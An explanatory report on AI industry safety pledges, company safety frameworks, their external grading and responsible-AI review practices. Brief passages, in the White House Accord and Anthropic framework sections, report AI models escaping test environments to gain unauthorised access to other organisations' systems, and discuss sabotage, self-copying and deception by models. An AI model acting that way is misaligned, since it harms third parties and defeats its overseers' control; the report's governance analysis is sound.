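IBM summarised its existing AI governance but included no framework for severe risks, while Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices. METR counted neither company as having kept the promise. The eight companies were about ten months late at the time, and some may have published a framework since.

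*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* also counted eight companies that had not kept their pledges, including all three Chinese signatories. Nationality only partly explains which companies did. G42 published a framework, but the Technology Innovation Institute, also based in Abu Dhabi, did not. In South Korea, Naver published one and Samsung did not.

Some of the eight might argue that they had nothing to report, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company that has fallen behind may have no such model. That would be a reasonable excuse for not running expensive tests, but a weaker one for reporting nothing, since a short statement could have told the public that the company had no frontier models.

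The pledge can account for at most nine of the 12 published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the summit. Some of the other nine companies might have published anyway, to reassure customers or to keep up with the first three.

Publishing a framework is also only the first level of evidence that a company has kept its pledge. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 frameworks included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies follow their frameworks.

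### Parallel pledges in China

Most large Chinese developers never signed the Seoul commitments, but many made similar ones in China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments released by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Baidu and Huawei signed too. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises the duties as setting up safety teams, testing models rigorously, protecting data and infrastructure, being more transparent and doing safety research.

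The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the language strikingly similar to Seoul's. Both sets of companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety structures. AGORA's short summary lists no counterpart to Seoul's thresholds or its promise to halt, the parts of the Seoul text most likely to cost a company money.

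In July 2025 the organisers expanded the pledge at a conference in Shanghai. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reported that the new version added international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the alliance's secretariat, planned to work with the signatories to carry it out through disclosure and testing. The academy is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the newsletter AI Safety in China describes it as central to the country's AI standards and safety evaluations.

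Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge therefore has a named body that intends to follow up on it. Companies may find that body hard to ignore because it is so close to a ministry. Outsiders will learn more if the academy publishes results for each company, as METR does for the Seoul frameworks.

In December 2025, eight Chinese consumer platforms, including JD.com and Douyin, signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association after an investigation raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated presenters and misleading marketing, according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). Because the pledge deals with these consumer issues, it should not count as evidence of work on severe risks.

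### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

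Each company committed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas from biosecurity to unintended hacking. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company addresses their findings.

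Recent incidents prompted the wording on hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. Three of the signatories had already experienced the failure they were promising to control, which makes progress easier to track than for a catastrophe that has never happened. But reported incidents could fall either because companies had better controls or because they were disclosing less.

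All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. None of the eight companies that METR counted as having no framework signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it either, though they had signed both earlier pledges. Later comparisons between the six and other developers will have to allow for the head start the six had in 2026.

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Deadlines followed a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The internal teams, the external auditors and an announced process for internal controls are due by 31 December. Reuters, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies had also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committees is less firm, as the companies "will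 aim" to have them meet by that same January date to review compliance with the Accord.

The task force following up on the Accord, the Super Intelligence Force, has another purpose. Trump announced it in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, described its job as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology. An official with that job has some reason to want safe models, since a serious accident could set the industry back, but may be reluctant to press a leading company in a way that slows it down.

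The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would take the steps regardless. Until a legislature codifies them, any legal liability for breaking the promise would have to come from other law.

### Precision, deadlines and verification

Wang and colleagues recommended that the next pledge state specific goals and what would count as evidence of meeting them, fit each company's duties to its role, and give the public a way to verify the results, including regular reports. The later pledges followed some of this advice.

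| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| A duty that is easy to check | Offer rewards for reports of flaws | Publish a safety framework | Hire an external auditor |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Assigned checker | None | None | Auditor hired by each company, then its board |
| Result | 52% of indicators met on public evidence | 12 of 20 published by December 2025 | Nothing due yet |

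The 2023 promise to share information was vaguely worded. Meta said it had kept the promise by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only information that a company shared beyond what it had already made public. Both readings fit the wording, so Meta could claim success while its critics recorded a failure. The Seoul commitment to publish a framework left less room for such disputes, although the cases of IBM and Samsung show that it left some.

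The Accord specifies who should check the controls much more precisely than what the controls should achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Until those standards exist, "minimum internal standards" could mean something different at each company, and a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards.

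The Accord also requires less than the Seoul text when something goes wrong. Seoul signatories promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their threshold. Under the Accord, a company must ensure that problems are fixed, but none of the four layers requires it to withhold the model in the meantime. The six companies have signed both pledges, so the stronger Seoul promise still applies to them, but the milestones set in December do not cover it.

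None of the three pledges does much to tailor duties to individual companies. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same Accord as OpenAI, just as Salesforce and Google had accepted the same commitments in 2023. Wang and colleagues pointed to a 2024 pledge against sexual abuse through AI-generated images as a better model. In that pledge, Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

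Verification under the Accord goes further than under the earlier pledges in one respect. An auditor working inside a company could establish whether it limits access to its model weights, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. However, the company chooses the auditor, the findings go to its board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. The public could end up knowing less about the Accord than about the Seoul frameworks, even if the checking is better.

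Publishing a summary of each audit would partly fix this. Anthropic already does something similar on a smaller scale, with a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommended this approach to other developers but noted that the page gives only Anthropic's own view of its record.

The December milestones would be easy to score by the method used for the 2023 commitments. Each of the six companies would get one point each for forming a team, hiring an auditor, announcing a process, adopting minimum standards and convening its board committee. But a company could earn all five points by 31 January 2027 before its auditor had tested any controls. The companies have not yet set a date for finishing the first audits.

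## Company safety frameworks: from danger thresholds to release decisions

The companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks kept the right to decide what went into them. Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence: the company names a risk, sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, applies safeguards, decides on release and later reviews the outcome. A company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, because each step depends on the judgement of the company's own staff.

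Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a good example of these steps. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and keeps a public log of changes to the policy.

### From a named danger to a release

Anthropic's policy names four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with some oversight of the company.

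A framework can fail at this step by leaving out a danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, noted that a February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to hacking, without explaining why. Hacking had only ever been a capability under assessment, not a formal category. The current policy still has no threshold for hacking ability, although Anthropic has since reported break-ins by its models. Stelling and colleagues found that none of 12 companies had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

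Companies then define how much ability is too much. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's equivalent, which METR reproduces, is "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from becoming harder to reach as other AI products improve. But neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is easy to measure, and careful experts could disagree about whether a model has reached either threshold.

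Putting numbers on danger thresholds helps less than one might expect. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9), because two years of progress happen in one.

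Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, AI tools that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere do not cross this part of the threshold. For example, if progress would have fallen to a third of its usual speed without AI tools, tools that keep it at the usual speed do not cross it, even though research is three times as fast as it would be without them.

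Anthropic's own experts run most of the tests, sometimes with outside help. Because a weak test understates the danger, testers have to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in 2024. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. One round of testing finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal. It also extended the policy's interval between rounds from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to estimate with confidence.

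Comparing the results with the threshold was harder than Anthropic had expected. Announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

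Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards for biological risks anyway. For automated research, however, it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, though it conceded that this assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It did not rely on that assessment alone and also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Both decisions may have been right, but as Williams and Freund explain, a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if that would require very costly safeguards or a pause.

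Safeguards have to block two routes to a weapon. An attacker could use the product to help build one, so Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It exempts only trusted users from this screening and pays outsiders who find ways around it. An attacker could also steal the model's weights and run it without any filters, so the company needs security controls too. Anthropic activated these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025. It expects them to keep working but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

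Staff draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release, and inform the board and the Trust. Both bodies must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

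At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but the company's leaders can overrule it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, want OpenAI to remove that power. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release independently of the company's executives. Letting someone overrule safety advisers is not necessarily a mistake, since advisers can be wrong, but it is dangerous because that person may also be responsible for revenue and release dates.

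The last stage is review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes any notable departures from the practices it set out before. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the public version omits important information and the company has concluded that a model crossed the automated-research threshold. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

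### Where the frameworks agree

METR compared the 12 published frameworks in December 2025 and counted how many included each of nine elements. Besides the capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release that nine companies included, it found:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
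| Security for model weights | 11 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies agree most on using safeguards and on being able to revise their safety frameworks, and less on testing models at full capability and on halting development or release. They tend to worry about the same dangers, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Fewer consider persuasion, models that copy themselves to other computers, or models that deceive their developers.

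Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A vague sentence about halting development counts the same as a precise one, so frameworks with all nine may still differ in how precise they are. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so its list partly reflects its own view of what they should contain.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

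Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure the strength of the commitments. In the revised version of their December 2025 study, they scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A company scores 25% if it partly addresses a criterion with sparse detail, and 75% if it covers the criterion well with minor gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The team weighted the criteria by its own judgment of their importance and grouped them into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four parts, for an average of 34%.

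| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8%, for Cohere, to 34%. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Such a company would score three times the median, which weakens the argument that the field is too young for stronger commitments. That argument is stronger for risk analysis, where even the hypothetical company would score only 39%.

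Much of the frameworks' weakness is in how they set thresholds. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, for instance as a probability of a given number of deaths, and every company scored below 25% on this. They also wanted each company to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. In a hypothetical example, a company could promise that once a model answers 80% of a set of expert virology questions, its filters must stop 99.9% of attempts to get such answers. Outsiders could check both numbers and would notice if the company later changed either.

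Most companies also scored poorly on who had the authority to block decisions. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies scored above zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The six companies whose frameworks have all nine of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%, and the other six scored 18% or less. METR's checklist therefore separates stronger frameworks from weaker ones fairly well, but a framework can include all nine elements and still commit the company to little.

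Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which a company can exceed or ignore, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company manages a third of its risks. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained them.

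The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it draws on practices that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this role and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it influenced the scores. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

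### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators, from safety tests and whistleblowing policies to military work. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, weighting the indicators within each area as they saw fit. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

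| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The grades use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. OpenAI has a C in the published scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is consistent with how the institute graded the other companies, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

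Four companies' grades fell between the two editions and only Meta's rose, but this is weak evidence that safety got worse across the industry. OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02 points. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. xAI fell further, from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh, and reviewers criticised it over Grok's reported mass generation of sexual images of children.

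The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still run careful tests. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

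The endorsement probably has little effect on the scores. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so if reviewers weighted all ten equally, it would determine a sixtieth of the total, or at most about 0.07 points. That is too little to change the order of the top four, but more than the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+.

Both assessments place Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the material on safety frameworks. The rankings differ for Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, because its framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could unfold, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, based on a wider range of evidence.

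### How the pause pledges weakened

A threshold matters most when a company reaches it without adequate safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the first version, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much wider, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that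 its promise was binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 keeps that division:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
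| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply safeguards at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Protect models even against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
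| Automated research | Improve security, monitoring and testing, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed teams nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

The two plans differ most clearly on novel weapons. Protection against well-resourced attackers would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe it as protecting against theft by states. Anthropic had previously treated security at about that level as its own future obligation. The rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place.

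Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards.

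Anthropic said that situation was its main reason for the change. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited the ambiguous tests, slow governments and safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

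This argument depends on how rivals would respond and on the type of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each add 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, its 4 points disappear. The pause increases the overall risk only if the other two together add more than 4 extra points, perhaps because they speed up or because the paused company has less influence over them. That could happen, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

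The case against Anthropic pausing alone is weaker when the danger is sabotage by its own models than when it is help with weapons, but the company's policy does not draw that distinction. A pause removes most of the danger that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work, whatever rivals do. It achieves little against weapons if rivals already sell models that give the same help, because an attacker can switch to one of those.

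Critics reply that a company that can rewrite its own rule is not bound by it. Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The critics are right that Anthropic holds the power. Nobody outside the company could veto the change, and it has issued four further versions of the policy since February, most with modest revisions. But the old policy seems to have influenced the company. Anthropic says it pushed staff to build better classifiers by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have kept its pledge to pause, because it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the safeguards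 might have been impossible to build.

Williams and Freund at first worried that the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they changed their minds. They had doubted that the company would pause, and came to think that an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still think a real pause would have drawn far more attention than a worrying report. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which include models used only inside the company. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggested firmer promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

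They also worried that competitors would copy the retreat without the added transparency. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if competitors act differently, and reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. METR had listed all four companies as having conditions for halting both development and release, but such conditions can remain in a document after exceptions have made them much weaker. If each company may relax its requirements because another has, one weak framework can also lower the standard for all of them.

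By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. As the institute noted, no company offered to go first, and none of the proposals settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

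## Responsible-AI teams, internal reviews and published documentation

Safety frameworks cover severe risks and leave the final decision to a few senior people. Fairness, privacy and similar questions usually go to a responsible-AI team, whose members have to persuade colleagues who want to launch on time. Their influence depends largely on whether the company's leaders let them delay a launch.

### Who can hold up a launch

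Suppose a company is building a tool that screens job applications. A reviewer from the responsible-AI team finds that the tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from other groups. She recommends retraining it on better data, which would take six weeks, and the product manager refuses. If the company's rules require her approval, the manager can't launch the tool until the two agree or someone senior decides. If she can only comment, the manager can note her objection and launch on time.

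| Part of the programme | What it does | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | State what the company will and won't build | None, unless someone with authority enforces them |
| Review team | Tests the product and recommends changes | Advice only, unless leaders let it require changes |
| Launch review | Checks the evidence before release | Can delay the launch if release requires its approval |
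| Required documents | Record the tests, limits and known problems | Can delay the launch if release depends on finishing them |
| Escalation | Takes a disagreement to senior managers or the board | Whoever hears the case can delay the launch |
| Reporting channel | Lets staff report a breach or a hidden danger | Can start an inquiry, but someone else must stop the launch |

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference to discuss this problem. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Few companies are likely to go that far. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule even its Safety Advisory Group.

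A reviewer without a veto has more influence early in development, when changes are easier to make. However, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that product teams often consulted responsible-AI staff only after training a model, when the launch date was close. Frontier developers now do some of this work earlier. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies were investing in tests they could run throughout development, though most testing still happened in-house.

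Even a strict launch review can come too late if employees are already using the model. In its index, the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before many employees have access.

### Whether written principles change decisions

There is some experimental evidence on whether written principles change what people do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked participants to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and showed them a short version. The other half heard only that the company had strong ethical standards.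 Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 scenarios, or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy data to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code.

Each half of the experiment had about 50 professionals, so it could have missed a small effect. Both halves had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the result only suggests that the ACM's wording added little to that message. The experiment didn't test how people would behave at a company that never mentioned ethics, or when a real deadline was at stake.

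Another scenario resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Among the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write it, and only one mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggested that real cases might influence developers more than a code does. That seems plausible, but the students who knew about the scandal may have differed from the rest in other ways.

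Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, asked AI start-ups about decisions they had made. They contacted 3,790 start-ups in early 2021 and received 225 responses (6%). Their main figures cover 160 start-ups, of which 93 (58%) had ethical principles for AI. Of the 160, 23% had turned down business because of their principles, 21% had dropped training data and 7% had dismissed an employee.

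Those percentages understate how often the principles mattered, because they include companies that had none. Among the 93 companies with principles, 40% had turned down business, 35% had dropped data and 11% had dismissed someone. More than half had done at least one of these.

The companies reported all of this themselves, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledged that the companies might have made some of the decisions anyway. Start-ups that took ethics seriously may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

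Outside relationships seem to affect whether start-ups adopt principles and act on them. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Those with experience of complying with the EU's privacy law were 18 points more likely to have dropped data. A partner that can end a data deal, or a regulator that can issue a fine, gives a start-up a reason to follow its principles. But better-run start-ups may also be more likely to attract such partners.

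The start-ups had 36 employees on average, so a founder who believed in the principles could often enforce them personally. In a company with thousands of employees, that job falls to people with much less authority.

### Why review teams struggle

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing responsible-AI work in 19 organisations. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most said their organisations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. A few organisations, however, had internal review boards and a way to take problems to management.

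Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found three main obstacles to their work. The first was pressure to meet launch dates. Product teams were generally friendly but resisted advice that would slow them down. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support her team in delaying a launch over an ethical problem.

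The second problem was measurement. Companies judged teams by revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff could rarely show what a prevented harm was worth. One interviewee had to look for proof that leaving a feature unrestricted would cost the company more than restricting it, and never found any. Engineers who agreed to run fairness tests asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

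The third was constant reorganisation. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and each reshuffle broke some of them. One intern had three managers in three months.

As a result, the same problem could be fixed in one team and ignored in another. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams build a better product. This can work when fixing a problem makes the product both fairer and better, as when a speech recogniser fails for people with a certain accent, but it is less useful when the safer product would make less money.

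Interviews like these are a good way to learn how reviews fail, but not how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who took part may have been unusually frustrated, or people with the worst experiences may have been unable to discuss them.

More recent research suggests that responsible-AI work has become more established but not much more powerful. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, companies had professionalised the work, and use of toolkits and guidelines had grown, but many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations.

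The evidence has large gaps. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the studies provide little evidence about Chinese developers. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible-AI programme.

Ordinary staff can also resist responsible-AI processes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes work with a technology organisation that wanted to spread such processes. The researchers expected to improve the organisation's tools, but found that getting staff to engage with them was the bigger problem. The study covered only one organisation and drew on five formal interviews and observation of meetings. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethics principles differed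 by role and region.

### Publication and missing documents

Publishing a system card puts pressure on a company differently than an internal review does. Outsiders usually see the card on launch day at the earliest, too late to inform their views on whether to release the model. The card can still influence the release if staff know in advance they will have to publish an embarrassing result. That pressure weakens if the company can publish late or decide that a model doesn't need a card.

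Some companies have released models without a system card or published one late. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google described the release as experimental and published a card a few weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it didn't need one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a card.

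Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on how the company classifies its own model. OpenAI's has some merit, since a model weaker than its predecessors may add little severe risk. But customers can build products on a model however the company classifies it, and they still need to know its limits. A rule requiring a model card for every model on general sale would leave less to dispute.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled three times, is the most detailed record of what companies publish. Each edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, but the method has changed so much that average scores are hard to compare across editions.

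| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six | New 100 | 41 | 95 |

In its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored companies only on what they had already made public. In 2024, researchers asked companies for reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the 21-point rise in scores to these disclosures. Some companies also set up internal processes to prepare the reports, which is good evidence that the index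 changed what they did, at least for a while.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37.

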